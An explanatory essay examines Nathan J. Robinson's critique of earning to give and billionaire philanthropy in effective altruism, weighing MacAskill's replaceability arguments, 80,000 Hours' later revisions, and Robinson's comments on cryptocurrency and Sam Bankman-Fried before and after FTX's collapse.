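# Nathan J. Robinson's critique of earning to give and billionaire philanthropy in effective altruism

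## What is earning to give, and who is the critic?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and acts on them. It took shape in the late 2000s, with Oxford as one of its centres. Its early career advice included the surprising suggestion that a graduate who wants to help the poor may help them more by working in a bank than in a charity. Choosing a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income is called earning to give.

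Nathan J. Robinson, a socialist writer and the editor-in-chief of the magazine Current Affairs, thinks earning to give is bad advice. He also objects to the movement's reliance on very rich donors. He made his case in pieces on billionaires and on cryptocurrency in 2021 and in interviews in 2022. His main statement of it is *Defective Altruism*, an essay that Current Affairs published in September 2022, weeks before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried. The online version also contains a bracketed update from after the collapse. In May 2023 the magazine published Robinson's conversation with the intellectual historian Émile P. Torres, another critic of the movement, as *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*.

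Robinson was initially sympathetic to EA. When he first heard of it, around 2013, the argument was that people have a duty to relieve suffering and should check that their efforts work, since many charities report what they spend but never carefully measure what they achieve. He writes in the 2022 essay that this sounded "rather compelling", and that GiveWell, an organisation that tests which charities actually save lives, "made plenty of sense" to him. He still expressed similar views after FTX collapsed. In the conversation with Torres, he credits EA with pointing out that a donation to the Princeton alumni fund is not morally equal to a donation to fight malaria, and he calls himself "a lowercase effective altruist", which he gives as his reason for being a socialist. He agrees with the movement that results matter, but disagrees about which methods achieve them and which are morally permissible.

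### From the drowning child to the bank

The moral starting point is an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You could wade in and pull the child out, and the only harm would be ruined clothes. Nearly everyone thinks it would be appalling to walk on. Singer asks what changes if the child is thousands of miles away and the money you would spend on new clothes could save the child's life. If distance makes no moral difference, buying the clothes looks a lot like walking past the pond. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 essay by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan for the London Review of Books, points out that by this reasoning, buying a cinema ticket or a second pair of shoes may be morally unacceptable too. Singer's organisation, The Life You Can Save, still uses the story to explain its mission in *The Drowning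 Child Thought Experiment*.

The pond argument gives people a reason to donate but no way of choosing a charity. GiveWell helps them choose by estimating how much it costs different programmes to save a life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four programmes, each with an estimated average cost per life saved for the money GiveWell directed there in 2022–2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation.

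GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million in its 2025 metrics year and estimates that the programmes will save 86,000 lives. These totals can't be used to calculate an updated cost per life saved, because the $427 million includes all grants, while the 86,000 covers only grants that had fewer deaths as a primary aim. Dividing them would give a plausible but wrong figure of roughly $5,000 a life.

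Singer is a utilitarian, meaning he believes the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Both sides acknowledge utilitarianism's influence on EA, but the two are distinct. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) identifies two utilitarian commitments that an effective altruist can reject. One is that people must devote all their resources to doing good. The other is that no moral rule ever forbids harming someone as a means to a better total. Without these commitments, effective altruism is the view that promoting the general welfare should be among the central projects of a person's life. This matters for earning to give because a person who accepts a rule against doing harm has a reason to turn down some lucrative jobs, however much they would donate.

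If saving a life has a price, then how much a person earns matters morally. Someone who can give $50,000 a year can save more people than someone who can give $5,000, so perhaps people should choose their jobs with that in mind. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, made this case in an early talk titled "Want an ethical career? Become a banker", and in 2011 he set up 80,000 Hours, a careers charity named after the length of a working life. A paper by MacAskill (2011) contains an early version of the argument, and *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) contains a fuller one.

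His example there is a graduate called Sophie. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000, live on $50,000 and give away the other $100,000. MacAskill has four reasons for the second option:

- Her donations would pay for a doctor in her place and for another one besides.
- She can send the money to the best programme there is, whereas as an employee she has to work for whoever will hire her. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
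- If the evidence changes in twenty years she can redirect a donation in an afternoon, which is more than she could do with a career.
- Somebody else would have taken the charity job, but probably nobody else would have made the donations.

He multiplies these together. Sophie funds two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good of her own charity job would have happened without her, so she does 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good by earning to give. MacAskill calls the inputs conservative, but they are guesses. The largest, the factor of ten, comes from the difference between the charities and has nothing to do with banking. If Sophie could get a job at one of the best charities, that factor would disappear and the advantage would fall from 40 to 4.

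The reasoning behind earning to give extends beyond malaria and charity as most people understand it. MacAskill says it holds for almost any cause that money can help, and his list of causes includes anti-capitalism. Srinivasan gives the historical example of Friedrich Engels, who worked at a Manchester mill and supported Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*.

### Replaceability as a sum

The last of MacAskill's four reasons is replaceability, which people tend to find either obvious or outrageous. It is the idea that your effect in a job is the difference between what you do there and what the person hired instead would have done.

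1. To find out what difference you make, compare the world in which you take the job with the world in which you don't.
2. Charity jobs attract many good applicants. If you turn one down, the charity hires the next person on its list.
3. That person is probably a little worse than you, but far from useless. In MacAskill's illustration Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, so her own contribution is one life a week.
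4. The bank would also hire someone else. But most people in lucrative jobs give away very little, so nearly all of your donation is money that charity would not otherwise have received.

Written out for a person who takes the lucrative job, the sum is:

**net good = D + [L(you) − L(other)] − [G(you) − G(other)]**

D is the good your donations do beyond what your replacement's donations would have done. L is the direct effect, good or bad, of the work in the lucrative job, and G is the good done in the job you gave up. In each bracket, "other" is whoever gets the post if you don't. A positive total means earning to give was the better choice.

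Srinivasan reports a case from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* that shows how much it can matter to subtract what a replacement would have done. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a 40-year career. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation over the same period saves around 580, at MacAskill's figure of $3,400 a life. The financier saves more even if the doctor gets credit for all 300. At GiveWell's current figure of $5,500, the same $2 million saves about 364 people, which is a much smaller lead (leaving aside inflation, which would also raise the donation). But if a replacement doctor would have saved nine-tenths as many lives, the doctor's own contribution is 30, far below the financier's at either figure. The argument for finance depends on replaceability a good deal more at today's prices than it did in 2015.

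### The law student

Robinson first came across this reasoning at a party for graduate students. By his account in the 2022 essay, a student sympathetic to EA was telling a law student not to become a public defender, a lawyer who represents people too poor to pay for one. He said she should join a big corporate firm instead and give most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity. He argued that someone else would take the defender's job if she didn't, while whoever took the corporate job in her place would probably keep the money. She became angry, which he took as a sign that she couldn't face the logic. Robinson doesn't know which job she chose. When he retold the story in the conversation with Torres, he was unsure whether she had been headed for a public defender's office or Legal Aid. The story relies on his memory of an argument from about a decade earlier, but its reasoning is close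 enough to MacAskill's to use in the calculation.

This example assumes she would give $60,000 a year, an invented figure because Robinson mentions no salary. For the cost of saving a life, it uses GiveWell's $5,500 for malaria nets, which is the highest of GiveWell's four figures and so the least favourable to the graduate student.

| Part of the sum | What it covers in her case | Value in the graduate student's argument |
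|---|---|---|
| D | $60,000 a year to a malaria charity, at $5,500 a life | about 10.9 lives a year |
| L(you) − L(other) | Her work for corporate clients, less the same work by whoever the firm would hire instead | 0 |
| G(you) − G(other) | Her work as a public defender, less the work of whoever would fill that post | 0 |

The total is about 11 lives a year, or about 15 if the money goes to malaria medicine at $4,000 a life. With both brackets at zero, only the donation is left. The student could therefore get from a claim about hiring to the charge, in Robinson's paraphrase, that she was "essentially murdering" the people her salary would have saved.

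He argued for only one of the two zeros, saying that her work at the defender's office would make no difference because the office would fill the post anyway. He doesn't mention in either telling what a corporate law firm does all day, which amounts to counting its impact as zero.

Assigning zero to the defender's job is also a stronger assumption than any in MacAskill's paper, where the replacement is slightly worse and the difference counts. A defence lawyer's work is hard to measure in lives saved, but health economists have a more widely applicable unit, the quality-adjusted life-year, or one year in full health. Srinivasan gives MacAskill's conversion as 36.5 of these to a life, so 10.9 lives come to roughly 400 healthy years. If a year in prison destroys half the value of a year (another invented number), the law student would have to spare her clients about 800 more years of prison,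 every year, than the next applicant would to change the answer. No lawyer is that much better than the runner-up. Someone who accepts the unit can therefore replace the zero with a generous estimate of her advantage and still conclude that she should join the corporate firm. The result changes more easily if the defender's office can't fill its vacancies, because G(other) is then zero and all of her work counts.

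In the 2023 retelling, the student also went further than MacAskill by calling her choice "immoral". MacAskill says at the outset that he is discussing only which career a person has most reason to pick insofar as they want to help others, not what anyone is obliged to do. On his version, the law student who becomes a public defender passes up a chance to do more good, but he leaves open whether that is wrong.

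The movement's own career advisers came to doubt that L(you) − L(other) is zero. Srinivasan reported in 2015 that MacAskill and 80,000 Hours had backed away from the simple replaceability argument because the comparison with a replacement was harder to work out than they had thought. She writes that there is good economic reason to think a person who goes into banking increases the number of bankers rather than just replacing one. In that case, some of the work, and some of any harm it does, would not have happened otherwise, so the difference is no longer zero. MacAskill stopped recommending the parts of banking he thought directly harmful, but he still recommended hedge-fund trading and management consulting. In July 2015, 80,000 Hours wrote that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term.

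## Why does Robinson reject earning to give, and do his objections hold?

Robinson doesn't dispute the graduate student's arithmetic. He thinks the method permits jobs that no decent person should take, that it leaves out work people do together, and that taxing the rich would do more than persuading a few of them to donate. He argues most forcefully about harmful jobs, and his main evidence is the paper in which MacAskill introduced Sophie and her two job offers.

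### The petrochemical engineer and the camp guard

MacAskill defends two claims in that paper. His Weak Claim is that donating from a well-paid, "morally innocuous" job, such as engineering, pharmacy or private medicine, is typically better than working for a charity. His Strong Claim is that donating from a "morally controversial" job is often better than donating from an innocuous one that pays less. He calls a job controversial when there is typically a strong moral reason against it that doesn't depend on its overall results. He lists work for petrochemical companies and the arms industry, along with some finance, such as speculation that makes wheat prices more volatile and so hurts the poor.

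In Current Affairs, Robinson criticizes MacAskill's hypothetical case of Sophie, whose best-paid option is engineering for a petrochemical company whose emissions harm people. MacAskill concludes that the harm gives her no reason to refuse, because she makes others worse off only if the company emits more with her than it would with her replacement. Robinson sees in this reasoning "the basic outlines of an EA argument" for becoming a concentration camp guard, provided the job pays well and someone else would take it. MacAskill puts camp guards in a separate class of "reprehensible" jobs, with hit men and child traffickers, but Robinson objects that it "remains unclear how one draws the line".

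Robinson quotes MacAskill accurately but leaves out his reasons for drawing the line. MacAskill says that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do a reprehensible job, and that anyone who did would find it harder to persuade others to give and would risk discrediting the whole idea. He also says that the moral reasons that don't depend on results are much stronger against guarding a camp than against engineering. When Robinson retold the argument to Torres in the 2023 Current Affairs conversation, he remembered MacAskill asking whether good people should become guards to keep the sadists out, but the paper contains no such passage. MacAskill does argue that a kinder person can do less harm in a bad job than their replacement would, but his examples are engineers, traders and Oskar Schindler.

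MacAskill's case for taking some harmful jobs is incomplete. He thinks such a job can be acceptable if nobody ends up worse off than if someone else had taken it. He compares this to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save nineteen people by killing one whom others would have killed anyway. He thinks a harmful job can also be acceptable if the donor foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, and the good is much greater. He requires a wide margin because it would seem wrong to kill 100 civilians in a bombing raid to save 101 others.

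A camp guard can't defend himself by calling the harm a side effect, because holding people prisoner is the job. But suppose the camp would kill the same prisoners whoever stood guard. Then a guard who gave away his wages would make no prisoner worse off, just as Jim makes nobody worse off. MacAskill suggests asking the worst-off people what they would want Sophie to do, and the prisoners would presumably prefer the donor to a sadist. The remaining objections are that the job would violate a decent person's integrity and discredit the cause. Schindler's case makes it even harder to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable jobs. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis, made them deliberately inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill fairly asks his critics to explain why Schindler was right, but anyone who admires Schindler has already accepted that a good person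 can work for the Nazis. If Robinson means that MacAskill never explains where the line is, he is wrong, though the explanation is weakest in the cases Robinson raises, as he says.

Chappell avoids the problem by defending only the Weak Claim. He accepts that a hit man or drug dealer may do a wrong that no donation can offset, and he treats the dispute over which other jobs belong with them as a distraction. He says that most careers are permissible, and that among those a person has a good moral reason to prefer the one that pays more if they would donate the difference. He suspects that people who insist on helping in person, even when their money would do more, are being self-indulgent. The Weak Claim is enough to cover the law student's case, because Robinson never argues that corporate law is harmful.

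### When a replacement only partly replaces you

MacAskill's petrochemical argument depends on someone else doing all the same work if you turn the job down, and often that won't happen. The main reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is that the employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary. This is one way earning to give could produce the extra bankers Srinivasan described. There are also knock-on effects. In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd describes a chain in which the person you displace takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on.

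If a job does harm H, and a share r of that harm would have happened anyway, the harm you add is (1 − r) × H. For MacAskill's engineer, r = 1, so she adds none. If r were 0.5, she would add half of H, and as 80,000 Hours put it, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The charity admitted that in its early days it had sometimes used the simple replaceability argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs, though its apology was mainly about people whom the argument had put off working for good organisations. It added that most moral theories that look beyond results don't excuse harm even when r = 1. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to do so. Jim's case differs because his shot saves nineteen other people. So any excuse for a harmful job has to come from the donations rather than from replaceability alone.

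*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an 80,000 Hours article that MacAskill co-wrote, first published in 2017 and revised since, contains a worked example of a person in finance who earns $200,000 a year and donates $50,000. The donations do about 57 times as much good as the job does harm. On the article's estimate, $1 to the Against Malaria Foundation does 80 times as much good as $1 given to a random American, so the donations are worth $4 million a year in those terms. A finance worker costs the rest of the economy about $70,000 a year, by a rough estimate.

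By default, 80,000 Hours holds that nobody should take a job that directly causes significant harm, however much good the salary could do. This rule makes sense even for someone who cares only about results, because people overestimate the benefits of what they already want to do, harmful work can change their character, and their reputation affects everyone they work with. As a rough guide, the charity suggests that an exception needs benefits about 100 times the harm, or anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times depending on a person's moral views. A much smaller ratio may be enough if the harm is a side effect or the people harmed agreed to the risk. On the figures above, the average finance worker falls short of 100. If half the harm would have happened anyway, the ratio doubles to 114, which is above the threshold. Whether the job is acceptable can therefore still depend on replaceability, and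 nobody has a good estimate of r.

Robinson would reject any such ratio. In a footnote, he imagines a billionaire who will donate enough to save 1,000 lives if he may first set a homeless man on fire. Robinson admits that he hasn't heard anyone in EA defend accepting the offer, but says that working at the consultancy McKinsey to pay for malaria prevention is "not much different". Every career does some harm, as 80,000 Hours points out (a doctor will sooner or later make a fatal mistake), and so does printing and posting a magazine. The two cases are very different because the amount of harm matters, and so does whether anyone intends it.

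Robinson has a better case against the worst jobs in finance, which the average hides. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who thinks the people who turned mortgages into securities would have to donate more "than they have ever made" to undo the damage. 80,000 Hours thinks something similar is plausible for some of the bank executives who oversaw bad lending before the financial crisis. Its list of jobs that probably do too much harm includes tobacco marketing, factory farming, weapons development and tax minimisation for the rich, and it thinks oil and gas may belong there too. In 2013, by contrast, MacAskill used arms and petrochemicals as examples of jobs that a donor could often justify taking. The movement's main careers charity now mostly agrees with Robinson about harmful jobs, though his essay doesn't mention the 80,000 Hours article.

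### Teachers, nurses and organisers

Robinson accuses EA of individualism. He starts with 80,000 Hours' advice that health and education in rich countries are probably not where you can do the most good, because so many people already work on them. He asks how anyone who accepts this could justify teaching small children or caring for the old, and he finds a "deep implicit devaluation of care work" in the advice. When he took the charity's career quiz, his top result was management consultant. More broadly, he complains that EA steers people away from projects "where together we can collectively make a huge difference" and towards whatever maximises one person's effect. He told Torres that in a political movement "you can't measure your individual impact".

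The advice about teachers is less insulting than Robinson makes it sound. Someone choosing a career needs to know how much good one more teacher would do, which may be little even though a country without teachers would be a disaster. MacAskill says in his paper that if everyone took his advice, the world would still need charity workers, farmers and train drivers. But Robinson is right about the attitude behind the advice. On the paper's last page of argument, MacAskill describes brilliant young people in "ethical" careers as "squandering the opportunity they had to do huge amounts of good in the world", and he calls the result a moral catastrophe. Robinson doesn't quote this passage, though it would have supported his criticism better than the quiz did.

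His claim about measurement is harder to defend. Chappell replies that if a preference for measurable results leads to worse choices, then anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for it. EA funders already pay for attempts to prevent human extinction, whose value nobody can measure. Someone who believes that civil rights activism transformed society can treat that history as evidence for joining a similar campaign now. They could estimate the value of joining by multiplying what the campaign could win by one member's share in winning it or, where success needs a certain number of people, by the chance that one more person is decisive. These would be guesses, but so was the factor of ten in Sophie's case. Robinson can still fairly say that people who like firm numbers will be tempted to consider only options like malaria nets.

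### A tax on Wall Street

Robinson would rather tax Wall Street than have altruists work there. He writes in Current Affairs that forcing the rich to pay is "far more effective" than relying on a few well-meaning people to spend decades in finance and donate. It's hard to dispute that a tax would raise more in total, but he is comparing an enacted law with one person's choice. A law student can't enact a tax herself, but she can campaign for one, so the fair comparison is between one donor and one organiser.

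Suppose, using invented figures, that a tax raises $100 billion a year and one organiser deserves 1/50,000 of the credit for passing it. She is then responsible for $2 million of revenue a year. How much of that helps the global poor depends on how the government spends it.

| Share of revenue that reaches the global poor | Total that reaches them each year | One organiser's share |
|---|---|---|
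| 1% | $1 billion | $20,000 |
| 3% | $3 billion | $60,000 |
| 5% | $5 billion | $100,000 |

At 1%, the law student would do more by donating the $60,000 assumed for her earlier. At 3% the two choices are equal, and at 5% the organiser matches Sophie's $100,000. The tax might also never pass, and a one-in-four chance of success would divide the organiser's figure by four. But if it passes, it might last much longer than the campaign. If ten years of organising won a tax that lasted forty, that would multiply the figure by four.

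The table counts the rest of the revenue as worthless, which is unfair to Robinson. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where $1 for malaria nets is worth 80 and $1 for a random American is worth 1, the law student's $60,000 is worth 4.8 million. If 2% of the organiser's $2 million paid for malaria nets and the other 98% did as much good as giving it to random Americans, her share would be worth about 5.2 million. (This ignores the loss to the people who pay the tax, which is smaller per dollar because they are rich.) So organising could well be the better choice, and it would break even if just under 2% of the money went to nets. But Robinson says only that the state would move the money to "where it can do more good", and rich countries spend most of their revenue at home.

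Chappell warns that a critic who talks one person out of donating an extra $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities is, by his calculation, responsible for about ten deaths a year. This is the graduate student's accusation applied to the critic. It holds only if the person does nothing comparably good instead, and someone who becomes a successful organiser might do as much good.

MacAskill is closer to Robinson on redistribution than either the essay or the conversation with Torres suggests. He writes that his argument works only because the people who own the world's wealth keep it, and that he would like to change this. If they shared it with the poor, his career advice would no longer hold.

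### An objection from inside

Calling for a tax instead of donations is one version of the systemic change objection, the complaint that EA favours individual giving over changing the institutions that cause poverty. Robinson reports the philosopher Brian Berkey's reply that critics who say changing institutions would help people more than charity does are arguing from EA's own premises, because they are making a claim about what does the most good. Chappell adds that if the evidence favours working for systemic change, EA principles favour it too, and if it doesn't, the critic has no reason to prefer systemic change.

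Robinson accepts Berkey's point that a person could be a socialist effective altruist, and calls himself a lowercase one. But he says he is judging the movement as it exists. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* ends with four suggestions, which amount to donating, making a plan, joining a mailing list and telling your friends. Only one of the seven steps against poverty in Singer's *The Life You Can Save* is political, and it is to ask your representatives to direct foreign aid to the poorest. Robinson notes that neither *Doing Good Better* nor Singer's later *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions labour campaigns such as Fight for 15.

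Chappell considers questions about the movement's sociology "of limited philosophical interest" and does not address them. He and Robinson therefore disagree less than it seems, since Chappell defends a principle that Robinson shares, not the movement's record. Robinson's criticism of that record is partly out of date. In *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of its current career guide, the charity 80,000 Hours praises Rosa Parks and the suffragist organiser Susan B. Anthony, and recommends government and policy as one of five main routes to doing good. Most of the policy jobs it describes are in government or think tanks, though, rather than in the mass movements Robinson wants people to join.

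### Did the movement change its mind for the sake of its image?

By 2022 EA's leaders were talking much less about earning to give. Robinson writes that this was "perhaps because" left-wing populism had made it unwise to recommend banking to idealists. He cites MacAskill's admission that giving the idea too much prominence "may have been a mistake".

That admission comes from MacAskill's July 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, where he also gave his reasons. He had polled himself and three colleagues on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should earn to give in the long term, and the answers ranged from 10% to 20%. EA organisations were reporting a greater shortage of talented staff than of money. Some people who earned to give could already pay several other people's salaries, and the foundation Good Ventures had billions of dollars and would need people to help spend it well.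 People who disagreed with him also argued from the movement's need for money and staff. Peter Hurford, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the right share was closer to 50% and perhaps as high as 80%, partly because each staff member at an EA organisation creates so many opportunities for donors.

Image did play some part in the change. MacAskill says the charity had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy, and he regrets how strongly the public came to associate the two. In the article on harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours also concedes that the link with finance put some people off EA. But MacAskill presents the public association as a failure to describe the charity's advice properly, and he gives separate reasons for changing that advice. The timing also gives Robinson little support, because in July 2015 Jeremy Corbyn wasn't yet Labour leader and nobody had yet voted for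 Bernie Sanders in a presidential primary, although Occupy Wall Street had begun in 2011.

80,000 Hours has since moved further from its early position. Its page *Earning to give*, updated in March 2023, defines the term as covering only jobs that the donor believes are morally neutral or positive. By that definition, MacAskill's petrochemical engineer would qualify only if she thought her job did no harm overall. The charity no longer thinks earning to give is typically the best way to make a difference. In its current guide, it treats the path "mostly as a baseline", good enough to save 100 lives or more over a career, and thinks most readers can do better through research, policy, communication or building organisations. It tells any Marxist who thinks all well-paid jobs are harmful that "earning to give probably isn't for you". Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 also reports a stronger focus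 on artificial general intelligence, a cause Robinson dismisses.

The guide also describes a public defender, Suzy Deuster, who took the job to give disadvantaged people a good legal defence. She came to think that she could help hundreds of people that way, but thousands or even millions by changing policy, and she eventually worked on criminal justice reform in the Executive Office of the President under Joe Biden. Robinson would presumably prefer that career to one at a corporate law firm. But 80,000 Hours presents public defence as a job to move on from, in a chapter that opens with Superman's "blunder" of fighting crime one case at a time.

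## What did Robinson say about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed?

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to follow the advice to earn to give. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who cared about animal welfare when MacAskill met him in 2012 and suggested the idea. Bankman-Fried went to the trading firm Jane Street, gave away much of his pay, and then founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. The EA Forum's page about him puts his peak wealth at an estimated $26.5 billion, all of which he had pledged to give away eventually. Robinson began by criticizing the cryptocurrency industry, more than a year before his essay on EA.

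### Cryptocurrency as a fraud

In April 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went public, and Robinson responded with *Why Cryptocurrency Is A Giant Fraud* in Current Affairs. He accepted that cryptocurrency could work as money, since anything can, but he called it a fraud because he thought the reasons ordinary people heard for using it were "deceptive or nonsense".

Promoters said Bitcoin was secure, for example, because nobody can reverse a payment. Robinson pointed out that this protects merchants, while a customer who pays a swindler can't get the money back. Promoters also promised privacy, but he cited an estimate that 99% of transactions go through exchanges, which have to answer subpoenas. They promised convenience, but by 2018 people had lost about a fifth of all bitcoins, probably for good, often because they had forgotten a password. Bitcoin's price fell 10% in a day while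 he was writing, and the network used as much electricity as a whole country.

Robinson invented the Nbuck, a slip of paper with his face on it, to show how a useless currency could still make people rich. He would print only 1,000 and sell them for a dollar each. If enough people expected the price to rise, it would. That would give people a reason to speculate in Nbucks, but not to buy groceries with them.

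Robinson wrote that cryptocurrency might well keep spreading, and he did not forecast a crash. He said he didn't much care whether people used it, though he would warn them to be very careful. The passage closest to what later happened at FTX quotes the journalist Doug Henwood, who said that fraud and theft are inevitable without a regulator, deposit insurance or a central bank. Robinson used the quotation to argue that adding those protections would leave Bitcoin with no purpose. He criticized exchanges like Coinbase for recreating banks, not for the risk that they might steal deposits.

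By May 2022 the cryptocurrency market was falling. Terra, a token whose makers promised it would always be worth a dollar, had dropped to ten cents within days. That month Robinson interviewed Nicholas Weaver, a Berkeley computer scientist, for the Current Affairs article *Why This Computer Scientist Says All Cryptocurrency Should “Die in a Fire”* (2022). Weaver called cryptocurrency a "self-assembled" Ponzi scheme, meaning that it paid early investors with later investors' money without anyone having planned it. He reasoned that a bitcoin produces no income, so its owner profits only if someone else pays more for it. He predicted that cryptocurrency would "implode spectacularly". Bitcoin miners had borrowed against their coins, so a fall in price would force them to sell, which would push the price down further.

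Weaver was right that more failures were coming, but he also doubted that there would be another bubble after Bitcoin's peak of about $60,000, and Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024. Neither he nor Robinson mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Weaver did name Alameda, guessing that the company behind another token, Tether, was lending it unbacked tokens in exchange for IOUs, which is not what prosecutors later proved. Robinson joked that Weaver was up against Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, who had both just appeared at a cryptocurrency conference, evidently Bankman-Fried's own in the Bahamas.

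### The September 2022 essay

Robinson criticized Bankman-Fried in his Current Affairs essay *Defective Altruism*. He wrote that 80,000 Hours "favorably profiles" Bankman-Fried as someone who founded a cryptocurrency exchange after being inspired by the arguments for earning to give. Robinson himself said that Bankman-Fried had "started a business helping people commit fraud" and was worth $22.5 billion. He added that Bankman-Fried had become a political mega-donor who gave to Joe Manchin, Joe Biden and the Democratic National Committee, tried to get effective altruists elected, and supported pro-crypto policies.

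In a footnote, Robinson says that an effective altruist who makes money from "planet-destroying cryptocurrency is just setting more people on fire", an image from his hypothetical about a billionaire who pays to burn a homeless man. He is referring mainly to pollution. The same footnote says it is "very easy to imagine an Effective Altruist supervillain", but his example is a virus researcher who decides that morality requires killing most of humanity. Another footnote quotes Torres's remark that the longtermist community, which gives priority to the far future, has welcomed unnamed people who "generated fortunes off Ponzi schemes".

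In the online essay, a bracketed "UPDATE" right after the sentences on Bankman-Fried reports that he has lost 94% of his net worth in a single day and that the authorities are investigating his firm. Robinson added this after the collapse in November, so his comment there that such collapses are "not uncommon in crypto" doesn't show what he expected in September.

### What he got right

FTX told customers their money was safe while Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda. As Neumeister reported for the Associated Press in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026), the appeal judges found that he used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on property, investments and political contributions. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay them. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors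 $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

Before the collapse, Robinson accused FTX of a fraud in which it helped other people sell worthless assets to the public, an accusation that would apply even to an honest exchange. He didn't say that FTX was taking customers' deposits or that it was about to fail. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of a different fraud, deceiving his own customers and investors, which would have been a crime even if cryptocurrency were a sound investment.

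Robinson still deserves some credit. He said that the money came from a harmful industry when 80,000 Hours was presenting Bankman-Fried as a good example, and he had warned readers that nobody protects cryptocurrency customers from theft. Anyone who took his advice to avoid cryptocurrency would have lost nothing at FTX. But he condemned the whole industry, so he would have said much the same about an exchange that never failed.

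### Blaming the journalists

Robinson raised this distinction later that November, when he interviewed Stephen Diehl, a software engineer and longtime critic of cryptocurrency, for Current Affairs' *The Entirely Predictable Collapse of FTX Exposes the Failures of Regulators and Journalists*. Robinson had claimed that all crypto is a scam, and he told Diehl that someone had responded by asking how anyone could have known what Bankman-Fried was doing with his customers' assets. So he asked whether FTX showed "inherent unsolvable problems" in crypto or only one dishonest man. He suggested that Bankman-Fried's business "didn't have to be a fraud" and wondered whether a more honest exchange could last.

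Diehl didn't really answer. He said that Binance, FTX's larger rival, had all the same red flags "and then some", and argued that crypto is a scam because it has no good use and hurts most of the people who buy it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why one exchange took its customers' money. Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering law in 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, but it stayed in business.

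Robinson thought financial journalists shared the blame because they had called Bankman-Fried a genius and an altruist. His best evidence was an interview in which Bankman-Fried described a common crypto investment scheme to Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist. Levine replied that Bankman-Fried seemed to be in the Ponzi business, and Bankman-Fried conceded that this had some validity. Levine said afterwards that the answer made him trust Bankman-Fried more, because it showed he wasn't a true believer. Robinson was shocked that no one took notice of the admission.

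Robinson hardly mentioned EA in this conversation. He called Bankman-Fried a major supporter of the movement and a "big do-gooder" who made cryptocurrency look respectable, but he didn't say EA had led Bankman-Fried to steal.

### The conviction and the repayments

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026 because he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

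He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon (The Straits Times, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). According to Hoffman's *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge* (2026), the kind of clemency Bankman-Fried requested takes effect only after a sentence is served, so it wouldn't get him out early. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review his case. The government has until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

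Customers have been recovering money through the bankruptcy. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July. Most customers are due more than their accounts were worth on the day FTX went bankrupt, but the plan values their holdings at that day's prices. Someone who had one bitcoin at FTX has a claim for about $17,000 plus interest, and has missed the later rise in bitcoin's price. Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the recoveries when he sentenced him.

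### Was effective altruism partly responsible?

EA organisations had a lot to lose. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund reported $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June and $160 million by September. These were commitments, and when the fund's staff and MacAskill resigned in November, they warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of them. Effective Ventures, the umbrella body that then included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

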